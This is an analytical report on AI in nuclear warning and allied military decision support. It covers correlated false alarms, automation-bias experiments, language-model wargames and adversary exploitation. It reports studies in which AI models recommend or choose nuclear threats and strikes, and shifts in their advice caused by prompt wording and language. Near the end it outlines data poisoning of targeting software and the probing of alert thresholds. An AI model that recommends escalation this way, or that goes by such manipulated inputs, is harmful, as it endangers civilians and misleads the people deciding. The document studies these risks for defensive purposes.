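| 10% | 49% |
| 50% | 16% |
| All | 9% |

Even a modest overlap in the causes of two systems' false alarms makes their agreement much less reliable. If a common fault affects one false alarm in ten, a warning from both systems is only slightly more likely to be true than false.

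Satellites and ground radars work on different physical principles, so a reflection that fools a satellite is unlikely to fool a radar. Waiting for both to confirm an attack would raise the share of attacks missed only slightly, from about 1% to about 2%. The bigger drawback is the delay, because a satellite can detect the heat of a launch almost at once, but a ground radar can't detect the missile until it rises above the horizon.

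The starting estimate matters too. If leaders in a crisis already put the chance of attack at 1 in 100, a single alarm raises it to about 91%. That may be reasonable if they have good evidence for the 1 in 100 estimate. But if predictive software produced that estimate from the same data that later set off the alarm, they would be counting the same evidence twice.

### Why allies may confirm one another's mistakes

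Suppose one ally's satellite picks up sunlight reflecting off a cloud, and an AI model labels it a launch. A second ally's software receives the label over the alliance's network and displays it, and that country's officers report a launch too. The headquarters now has reports from two governments, but only one sensor has detected anything. Sharing the model could cause the same problem even if the allies used different satellites, because both copies might misread the same reflection.

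Hays warns that AI could spread false alarms through allied data in this way. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, argues more broadly that a small error in one connected system can grow as others build on it. Neither documents an AI false alarm spreading among allies like this, so the danger remains an inference from how the systems work.

Alliances are also well placed to avoid mistaking repeated reports from one source for independent confirmation. Their members own different sensors in different places, and NATO's version of Maven can run models from several companies. A common procedure could require each report to name the original sensor and model, so that officers count independent sources rather than allies reporting. A standard report format would make checking easier, but checking could become less useful if allies also standardised the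 sensors and models behind the reports.

### Petrov's false alarm

In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko showed an incoming American nuclear attack. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly reported it to his superiors as a malfunction. Horowitz argues that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the system. Keating (2026) observes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that Petrov is probably the sort of person people imagine when they call for a "human in the loop".

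Petrov's judgment fits the arithmetic above, in which a single alarm was false about nine times in ten. Soviet leaders, however, might have started from a much higher estimate of the chance of an attack, since their RYaN intelligence programme was already looking for signs of a Western first strike. If Petrov had reported an attack, they could still have doubted it, so it is uncertain what they would have done.

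The incident shows that a person can catch a machine's error, but not how often people will. An officer who dismissed every alarm would almost always be right, but would miss a real attack. A safeguard that depends on one person's temperament is also hard to reproduce. Oko did not use machine learning, and Horowitz worries that states which trust newer systems more may employ fewer watch officers or none.

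In 1979, an error with a training tape set off a false warning at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. Hays notes that officials held a conference to assess the threat but did not go on to the next stage, a missile attack conference. The procedure let them stop between the two stages without relying on one officer to defy the system.

### AI in American nuclear command and control

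Accounts differ on how far AI has entered nuclear command and control. In September 2025 Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate it directly. In January 2026 Hays reported that the United States had not explicitly decided to put AI into the critical decision points. But in September 2026 Kimball wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to integrate AI tools into their nuclear command systems.

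Part of the disagreement is about what counts as nuclear command. Public evidence of AI in American missile warning is fairly strong. Besides Northrop Grumman's software, Agahi reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data to identify threats. Neither project would let software order a launch. Kimball's article names no nuclear command programme, so it is better read as a warning about where the use of AI is heading than as proof that AI is already used in launch decisions.

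American policy keeps that decision with people. The defence law for 2025 states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for human action to carry out a president's order. In March 2025 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, promised that people would stay involved in every step critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and analysis, but the promise does not specify what people must check.

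Shanahan thinks AI's indirect influence on nuclear decisions may be the hardest to control. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and many ordinary intelligence systems feed into them. A president might receive an assessment without knowing that AI had shaped it. Shanahan therefore wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

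### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a periodic examination of a country's nuclear systems for weaknesses that could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* describes safeguards such as coded locks on weapons and a rule that no single person can launch them.

Fail-safe reviews predate modern AI. According to the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*, a U.S. advisory committee produced a fail-safe report in 1992. Former Senator Sam Nunn, who initiated that work, proposed in 2020 that every nuclear-armed state carry out a review. Congress ordered a new U.S. review in December 2021. The reviewers finished it in 2024 and briefed Congress.

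Calls for further reviews increased in 2026. In February, five organisations used the European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026) to ask all nuclear-armed states to strengthen their protections against false warnings and unauthorised use. In July, an assembly of Nobel laureates and others adopted the Rome Declaration, which called for reviews of whether AI could manipulate nuclear forces or take control of them without authorisation.

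The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) argues that older fail-safe reviews assumed a system would behave largely as designed and that engineers could test it adequately, which may no longer hold. Reviews of systems that use AI would also need to examine whether someone could corrupt the AI's data, who is responsible for its output, and whether people can still interrupt it. The European Leadership Network wants states to repeat the reviews as the technology changes.

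A government can begin a review without negotiating with anyone, so reviews are among the easier safeguards to adopt when relations are bad. A rival can't easily verify the result, though, so a review may prevent an accident without calming the rival's fears. The 2026 proposals also concern national reviews, but if an American warning display uses an ally's radar or a shared AI model, American reviewers would need that ally's help to find out whether two apparently separate alarms could come from the same fault.

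## Do military users trust AI advice too much or too little?

Requiring a person to approve each action is a safeguard only if that person can tell good advice from bad. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. In a crisis, it might lead an officer to pass on a false warning and set off a response by mistake. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output even when it is more reliable than one's own judgment. An officer might then dismiss a true warning, and an attacker who expected this would be less deterred.

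Legal and ethical writers have worried mostly about automation bias. For example, *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) warns that cognitive bias and speed can distort human oversight of targeting. But two experiments on military personnel, both published in 2026, found less deference to AI than these writers expect. Neither experiment tested a procedure that allies share or measured escalation between states.

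### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The cadets took part in May 2025. The researchers drew the public sample from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults, keeping only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

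Participants decided whether an aircraft was their own country's or an enemy's by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds they identified ten aircraft, with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds a recommendation appeared after their first answer, and they could keep that answer or change it. The experimenters told participants that the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this adviser was extensively tested or still in testing. They made the advice right or wrong at random.

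The main results come from the five easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice and the public in 9.0%, including rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). These estimates adjust for age, sex, skill at the task, and knowledge of and trust in AI.

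Cadets also sensibly gave more weight to an adviser described as well tested, changing their answers in 8.5% of rounds, compared with 4.6% when the adviser was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to them. The young, educated public barely responded to either the adviser's testing status or whether it was an AI.

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) goes further than the experiment supports, because the experiment did not train anyone. It compared two existing groups, three years apart. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the public. Guessing would give about 50%, so the public had more reason to rely on advice. The gap between the groups remained after adjustment for practice scores, but people's knowledge of AI did not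 predict who would be misled, which weakens the idea that AI education protected the cadets. Military training in general, or the kind of person West Point admits, might explain the result equally well. Horowitz told Defense One that training could reduce automation bias, but that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

The setting was also very different from combat. Cadets filled in a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, and wrong answers put no lives at risk. The experiment tested whether people act on bad advice, but not whether they fail to act because the machine raised no alert, which is the more dangerous error if a warning system misses an attack.

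### Did the cadets distrust AI?

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. These figures probably overstate aversion, because the study counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer. People who were already right had no reason to change their answer when the AI agreed, so they were counted as rejecting its advice.

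The totals suggest that the study included rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice. The analysis covers 516. If it had included only rounds in which the AI disagreed with the cadet, the total should have been roughly half that. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from cadets' confidence in their first answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence that cadets resist bad advice than that they fail to use good advice.

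### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026) used a task closer to war. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real AI targeting system and ran two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel decided whether to approve strikes. Participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the AI, and the gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, adds that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limits.

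The cadets treated AI and human advisers much alike. Higher stakes may explain the difference, since research outside the military also finds that people grow warier of algorithms as decisions become more serious. The studies also measured different things. Kahn and colleagues could count mistakes because they knew which advice was right. The Israeli experiments compared how often people approved strikes, and preferring human intelligence is a mistake only if the AI is at least as reliable.

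The Israeli results seem to conflict with press reports from Gaza that operators approved targets suggested by the Lavender system in as little as 20 seconds. One reader of *AI for Military Support*, Schneier's (2026) blog post about the experiments, wondered whether people behave differently when they know researchers are watching. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting, think the accounts of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the confidence threshold in the rules of engagement mattered more than the psychology of the person approving each target.

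Officers' reluctance to approve individual strikes proposed by AI may also do little to limit a war as a whole. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that finds 50 a day. If officers approved 60% of the targets that people proposed but only 40% of those the AI proposed, approved strikes would still rise from 60 a year to 7,300.

### What explanations change

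When participants in the Israeli study received more detailed information behind each recommendation, they no longer responded differently to AI and human intelligence. *Black Box Warfare* concludes that explanations reduce algorithm aversion and lead people to evaluate AI advice more thoughtfully.

Closing the gap helps only if people get better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. An explanation that made every recommendation more persuasive would replace aversion with automation bias, and could remove a useful hesitation in the cases that put the most civilians at risk. Kahn and colleagues note that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. In the research they cite, the designs that work best make users think critically and verify the output.

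Software might label a vehicle a missile launcher and add that it matches three earlier images. That sounds convincing, but an officer can't judge the match without seeing the images. If the display shows them, the officer can compare them and may notice that all three came from one satellite on one cloudy morning.

Even a good explanation covers only what the system displays. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes two failures. In ordinary automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. In the second failure, software removes the alternatives before the commander sees them. The commander's approval offers no protection against this second failure, and neither experiment tested for it.

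### The USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Hays treats the case as a warning about hasty automation. Kahn and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson, arguing that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

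*The Fog of War*, a US Navy history (Cox, 2018), supports most of this reading. Aegis detected the plane's civilian transponder signal soon after take-off, and the ship's radar showed it climbing. But an operator had linked the plane to a military signal, which probably came from a fighter on the ground at the same airport. A sailor checked the flight schedule and found no match, partly because the control room was dark and the flight had left 27 minutes late. The ship was fighting Iranian speedboats at the time, and its crew became convinced that a fighter was descending to attack.

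The crew overrode correct data, but a confusing feature of the computer system also contributed to the mistake. The system had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one, 4474, to an American jet over the Gulf of Oman. When Captain William Rogers asked about 4474, the crew replied that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the American jet but not the airliner.

Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the descent report less weight. He argued, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, that the report came only 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers fired, after Rogers had obtained permission. He added that even without the military signal, the plane would have remained "unidentified, assumed hostile". That default meant the crew had to prove the plane was harmless, with very little time to do so.

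Commander David Carlson of a second American ship, the frigate *Sides*, saw the plane climbing steadily, detected none of the emissions he would expect from a fighter, and correctly judged it to be an airliner. He did not transmit his assessment because he assumed that the more advanced radar on *Vincennes* gave its crew a better picture. Carlson deferred to that ship's system in the same few minutes that its own crew disbelieved the system's accurate data. A rule requiring each ship to report its own identification might have prevented the attack.

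### When the system is usually right

The advice in the West Point experiment was wrong about half the time. An armed force would deploy only a far more accurate system, and people tend to check a machine less when it rarely fails. *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College publication, cites the argument that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable.

A more accurate AI system can leave more bad advice uncaught if its users trust it more and check it less. Suppose one system gives bad advice 10% of the time and its users, who know its faults, catch four-fifths of the errors. They miss bad advice in 2% of cases. A better system gives bad advice only 3% of the time, but its users trust it and catch only a fifth of the errors, so they miss bad advice in 2.4% of cases.

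The cadets also gave their own answer before they saw any advice, whereas Maven's analysts see the software's label before they judge the image. People who have already committed to an answer may be harder to mislead, so the experiment could understate automation bias among users of systems like Maven. As a simple safeguard, allies could test having officers record their own judgment before the software shows its recommendation.

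### Can one rule suit every ally?

A second officer, like a second warning system, adds protection only when independent of the first. If two officers judge independently and each would accept 8% of wrong AI recommendations, both would accept only about 0.6% of them.

Requiring a second approval also gives officers another chance to reject sound advice. The table uses invented figures for two allies, one whose officers trust AI readily and one whose officers are wary of it.

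| Share of recommendations approved | One officer | Two independent officers |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting ally, sound advice | 95% | 90% |
| Trusting ally, bad advice | 20% | 4% |
| Wary ally, sound advice | 60% | 36% |
| Wary ally, bad advice | 5% | 0.25% |

The rule makes the trusting ally much safer, and that ally loses little. The wary ally had few errors for the rule to prevent, and it now leaves nearly two-thirds of sound recommendations unused. If those recommendations were warnings of an attack, an adversary who knew the rule would have good reason to lower r, its estimate of the probability of a response.

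Real forces may well differ in this way, as the publics of allied countries do. Trust also varies within a force. American troops' willingness to work with AI depends on technical, operational and oversight conditions, according to Brookings' *Trust but verify*. The draft Australian procedure calls in a second officer when expected civilian harm is high. The Israeli evidence suggests that officers are already most sceptical of AI in such cases. Harm to civilians is reason enough to keep the check, but automation bias may be a bigger problem in routine decisions that the draft leaves to one person.

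A short training course shared by every ally could also make some officers trust AI more without making them better judges of it. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier work on the nine-country survey, which found that automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overrate what they know. They also found that the cadets had lower automation bias but not lower aversion, and suggest that the two problems may need separate remedies.

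Allies could instead agree on what an officer must see, such as the source data and the system's test record, and on how many errors are acceptable. Each force would then test its own officers on cases with known answers and use the results to decide how many approvals to require. The allies would have to accept that some forces respond more slowly than others.

A shared rule could also lead officers to trust AI too much, even if they would not do so on their own. Kahn and colleagues warn that standard operating procedures might instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The people who wrote the procedure would then have made the mistake, so training individual officers to be sceptical would not fix it. Kahn and colleagues suggest that experiments on teams could test this, which would be closer to how an allied headquarters works than surveys of individuals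 are.

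## Do AI models advise escalation?

In simulated crises, language models often choose threats and sometimes choose nuclear weapons. How often they do so depends heavily on the model, the rules of the game and the instructions. A model that leans towards escalation could skew the options that reach an officer, even if the officer checks each one carefully. Most of the evidence comes from tests without human users. None of the evidence comes from tests of a procedure that allies share, though some of it shows what could happen if several countries consulted the same model.

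### How a language-model wargame works

A language-model wargame begins with a written scenario. A program gives the model a description of which country it leads, what has happened and which actions it may take. The model chooses from these actions, the program determines the consequences, and the next turn begins. Researchers score each action by how escalatory it is so that they can compare games.

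Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested five models in an early simulation, reported in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). According to Elbaum and Panter's *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), a single model played all eight countries in each run for 14 simulated days, and each country chose from 27 actions. Scores ranged from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. One nuclear attack therefore offset 30 such steps, so the average scores depend heavily on rare, extreme choices. All five models were prone to sudden escalation, with no predictable pattern.

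In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) asked 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to advise a US president during a fictional crisis with China. They also had three OpenAI models simulate similar teams, using the backgrounds of the first 107 experts. Models and experts chose about half of the 21 possible actions equally often, but the models could be more aggressive. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. When the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels. Developers have long since replaced the models in both 2024 studies.

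### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next action, announced an intended action and then privately chose its actual one. Both sides moved at once. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two scores, and a large enough lead ended the game.

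Random accidents could also escalate the crisis. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, even just announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing that action with one up to three steps higher. The program told only the side that had the accident that the change was accidental.

At least one side reached 450, the score for a tactical nuclear strike, in 95% of the games. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats and strikes. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight options for conceding or withdrawing. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, or 6.9% of the time.

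The 95% figure is an upper limit on actual nuclear use. Two threats against cities score 850 and 950, so a side that only made those threats would also pass the 450 threshold. Payne notes three times when a model threatened a strategic strike before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The figures also include accidents. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, counts 46 accidents and objects that they could only escalate the conflict. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, which Gemini chose deliberately in one. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in another and a set of tactical strikes in the third, and the program turned both into attacks on cities.

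The absence of concessions is also partly due to the rules. The side that made the tougher move gained territory, so a side that conceded lost ground immediately and benefited only if its opponent responded with restraint. A real government might concede something to save lives or win allied support, but the scoring did not reward either.

### Deadlines and credibility

GPT-5.2 escalated much further when it faced a deadline. In games without one, it lost all four matches against other models, and its median peak score was 175, the score for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. In games with deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, it won six of eight matches, its median peak rose to 900, and it reached the tactical-strike score every time. In one game it mostly held back for 18 turns, then chose multiple nuclear strikes on turn 19, when Gemini had expected a conventional attack.

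Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the experiment can't fully isolate the effect of time pressure. In one scenario, each side was told that it would probably survive if it struck first and would be annihilated if it hesitated. Those are the conditions of an unstable crisis, and a model that escalates in them may be following its briefing. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a model by how it behaves when it has plenty of time.

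Payne also concludes that high mutual credibility sped up conflict, but the evidence that credibility itself is dangerous is very weak, because each pairing played only one game and the Claude and GPT-5.2 self-play games used different scenarios. When Claude played itself, each side generally treated the other's signals as credible, and the game reached the nuclear level by turn 4 and ended on turn 7. GPT-5.2 also had high mutual credibility when it played itself, but that game lasted 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Gemini's copies treated each other as untrustworthy, and their game reached the nuclear level on turn 1.

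GPT-5.2's losses suggest a simpler explanation. Its opponents often believed its signals but learned to expect restraint, so they kept advancing. In the deterrence inequality, a reputation for honesty raises r, the attacker's estimate of the probability of a response, only if the defender honestly signals that it will respond.

Payne warns that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding. Developers have since replaced all three models, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how current systems behave.

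### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of long games. In 76 escalation scenarios, a model advised a named nuclear-armed state and picked one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat, or nuclear force. Eight models answered every prompt five times. Depending on the model, between 8% and 23% of answers chose nuclear threats or nuclear use, but less than 2% of each model's answers chose nuclear use.

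Part of the gap between this figure and Payne's 95% arises because they count different things. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include at least one nuclear strike (1 − 0.98³¹). The rest of the gap may come from the threats and accidents included in Payne's count, an opponent that keeps escalating, or rules that reward the tougher move.

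The models were also inconsistent. They gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of escalation prompts, and on 24% they chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. They also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (about 10%). This difference may be reasonable, since some states' doctrines threaten early nuclear use.

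Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts the same questions, so we can't tell from the results whether 8% or 23% is too high. They also did not include consulting allies, sending a private signal or asking for more information as options, though these are often sensible first steps for a member of an alliance. An adviser with those options might recommend fewer threats.

### Why do models escalate?

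One possible cause is the models' training data. Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that the classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and relatively few texts explain how to end a nuclear crisis or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public so that opponents will believe their threats. Training a model on those statements doesn't expose it to the private doubts behind them.

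League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the escalation comes from the design of the games instead. They had AI models play two nuclear states in a border crisis, choosing their own goals and describing their moves freely. The states found ways to avoid war, even after one received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that state to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear.

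League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their setup differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Their models had no menu and, at first, no assigned goal. League and Dawson conclude that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation. They propose running one fixed model through one scenario a few hundred times while varying the goals and the menu separately.

Goals can't be the whole explanation, because models given the same goal behave very differently. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a nuclear-armed state facing an opponent that could not retaliate. In one version, the state was already sure to win without a nuclear strike. Given identical English instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 never recommended a launch in 30 runs, while GPT-5.2 recommended one every time. The models' training must explain at least part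 of that difference, but it is unclear whether the cause is the text used in initial training or later training on human feedback.

### Can simple changes reduce escalation?

Elbaum and Panter reran the neutral scenario of the 2024 game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and tried changes that an ordinary user could make. In one test they lowered the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. In the others they added short instructions to the prompt.

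| Change | Fall in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.5 | 38% |
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.01 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | 8% |
| Instruction to balance goals against risks | 28% |
| Instruction to consider ways to de-escalate | 57% |

Lowering the temperature makes a model's most likely choice more likely. Suppose a model would recommend talks 70% of the time, mobilisation 25% and a strike 5%. If each recommendation is treated as a single choice, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. Talks rise to about 88%, while mobilisation falls to 11% and a strike to 0.5%. If the starting probabilities for talks and a strike were swapped, the strike would rise to 88% instead. A lower temperature therefore makes advice more consistent, but makes it less escalatory only if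 the model already tends to recommend restraint.

The instruction to consider de-escalation also eliminated nuclear actions. The original version averaged 0.08 nuclear actions per country per game, or about six across eight countries and ten games, so the fall to zero is based on few events. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries achieved their objectives, so a system that recommended surrender in every crisis would have scored very well even though it would not deter anyone.

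A game about a dispute inside NATO gives further evidence that the wording of prompts affects escalation. Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, had eight models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a crisis over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt raised the possibility of American coercion. Prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back almost to its starting level.

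Instructions that look harmless can make a model more likely to recommend escalation. In the scenario where the state was already winning, Touchent found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear launch in 40% of runs with an ordinary English prompt. The rate rose to 93% when the prompt also told the model to do all its reasoning in English, but was 37% when the same English prompt told it to reason in Japanese. An alliance might easily require English-language reasoning so that every officer can check it. This test suggests that allies should measure how such a rule affects the advice before they adopt it.

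### One model in every capital

League and Dawson point out that every copy of a model has the same biases, and that running it repeatedly does not remove them. If five allied governments ask one model about a rival's military exercise, and the model tends to treat exercises as preparations for attack, it may advise all five to mobilise. The apparent agreement would have a single source, as with a false alarm repeated across an allied network. If they all followed the advice, the rival would see five countries mobilising at once.

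Allies using the same model could also receive conflicting advice. In the benchmark, recommendations often changed depending on which state the model was advising, so Britain and France could give one model the same facts and get different answers. Their advice could differ by chance as well. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one out of five runs of a prompt, two allies that each run it once will get different answers on whether to make the threat 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). Each might then think that the other has a different policy, when the difference came only from random variation in the model's output.

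Allies who prompt the same model in different languages could also get different advice. In Touchent's scenario of certain victory, switching the prompt from English to French cut Claude Sonnet's launch rate from 40% to zero but raised Gemini Pro 3.1's from 53% to 100%. Each figure comes from 30 runs in an artificial game that made launching the winning move, so the results are weak evidence about real crises. They do show that testing only in English could miss a problem that appears in a French headquarters, and that a change that makes one model less likely to launch may make another more likely to.

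Shared tests could find many of these problems before a crisis. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating each prompt, shuffling the order of the options, varying the state being advised and checking whether the options leave out sensible answers. Allies could also test in their own languages and under realistic deadlines. They could agree to circulate the results of many runs instead of one recommendation, so that a minister would learn, for example, that a model proposed a threat in 20 out of 100 runs. If the tests exposed a bias, allies could send a corrected instruction to every headquarters at once.

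A bad correction would spread just as quickly. To limit that risk, allies could test proposed settings on several models. NATO's Maven system can run models from different companies, which would make comparison easier. The tests should include scenarios that call for a firm response, because software that always advised restraint could weaken deterrence. Allies could also keep using the model version they tested, since a developer's update might undo the correction.

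### From AI leaders to human ones

Payne's models made the decisions themselves, whereas a decision-support system advises a person who can reject its advice. Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide evidence about models, not about how people behave in a crisis. Payne suggests that models may cross the nuclear threshold so readily because they lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. A human leader given the same advice might still feel that fear.

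The effect of advice depends on how much it changes what leaders do. Suppose leaders without AI would escalate in 5% of crises. A model recommends escalation in 20% of crises, and leaders escalate in 15% of those cases. It recommends restraint in the other 80%, and leaders escalate in 4% of those. The overall rate would be 6.2% (0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 4%), slightly above 5%. If leaders followed escalatory advice 60% of the time, the rate would be 15.2%. Wargames between models can help estimate how often models recommend escalation, but not how leaders respond.

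People may also think highly of an adviser without acting on the advice. In an experiment on charitable giving, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but their final donations did not differ between those who received AI advice, human advice or none. Charitable giving is very different from deciding whether to go to war, but the result shows why ratings of an adviser are a poor substitute for measuring decisions.

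A wargame with human players on one side comes a little closer to an allied crisis. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which 15 NATO defence attachés and other military representatives played against ChatGPT, which acted as Russia. The prompt penalised escalation, and the AI never made a direct nuclear threat. However, it invented a legal justification for Russia's presence near Svalbard and paired a complaint to the United Nations with staged media footage. The allies split over whether to keep pressing or show restraint. Experts on Russia thought the AI was more measured than the Kremlin would be. The game showed that AI-generated moves can influence an allied debate, but it did not test whether the players would follow an AI's advice, because the AI was their opponent.

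A more direct test would compare the decisions of allied teams in the same crisis, some with an AI adviser whose tendencies are known and others with no adviser. Researchers could then vary the model's instructions to see whether teams given calmer advice make calmer decisions or ignore the advice. Jensen and colleagues call for research on whether models' tendencies change the decisions of people who use them.

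## Can an adversary exploit a shared procedure?

An adversary that learns how an alliance uses AI could keep its provocations just below the level that would trigger a response, corrupt data that every member relies on, or break in through the member with the weakest security. These are the strongest reasons to think that standardised procedures weaken deterrence. They rest mostly on reasoning about incentives and civilian research into AI errors. None of the studies below tested an attack on a shared allied procedure.

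### Staying below the threshold

Provocations can be rated from 0 to 10, where 1 is a drone briefly crossing a border and 10 is an invasion. As in the earlier example, a rival gains 10 if an act goes unanswered and loses 40 if the allies respond, so it can expect to gain from an act only if the chance of a response is below 0.2.

Suppose the allies adopt a common rule under which they never respond to acts below level 5 and always respond to acts at level 5 or above. A rival that knows the rule can do anything below 5 without risking a response. If the chance of a response to an act at level x is instead x/10, the rival expects no gain from acts at level 2 or above. The fixed threshold therefore fails to deter acts from level 2 up to 5 that the graduated response would deter.

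Vagueness helps only if the rival thinks the allies might act. In a badly divided alliance, the chance of a response might rise to only 0.15 even for an invasion. The rival would then expect to gain from every act, and the clear rule would work better because it at least deters acts from 5 upwards. The table shows what the rival expects to gain or lose in each case.

| Level of provocation | Clear rule, response from 5 | Chance of response x/10 | Divided alliance, chance rising to 0.15 |
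|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 9.25 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 10 | −10 | 7 |
| 5 | −40 | −15 | 6.25 |
| 10 | −40 | −40 | 2.5 |

For simplicity, the prize is the same at every level of provocation. In practice, a bigger provocation usually gains more, so a rival facing the clear rule would probably act just below level 5.

The *Allied Autonomy* article in Global Security Review argues that China has worked below the threshold of armed conflict for more than a decade, using maritime militia and aggressive air intercepts, and that Russia has done the same to NATO members in the air and under the sea. It adds that a rival can work out the allies' rules by watching how they respond. Software could make this easier. If a warning system always raises an alert at the same point, a rival may be able to find that point with a few test flights. If every ally has configured the system identically,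 the rival needs to test only one of them.

### Poisoned data and forged orders

Data poisoning means planting false or mislabelled examples in the data that an AI system learns from or uses. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin-Greenberg, 2020) describes an experiment in which poisoned data caused an algorithm to mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs. A military rival could try to make target-recognition software overlook missile launchers or label civilian buildings as military ones.

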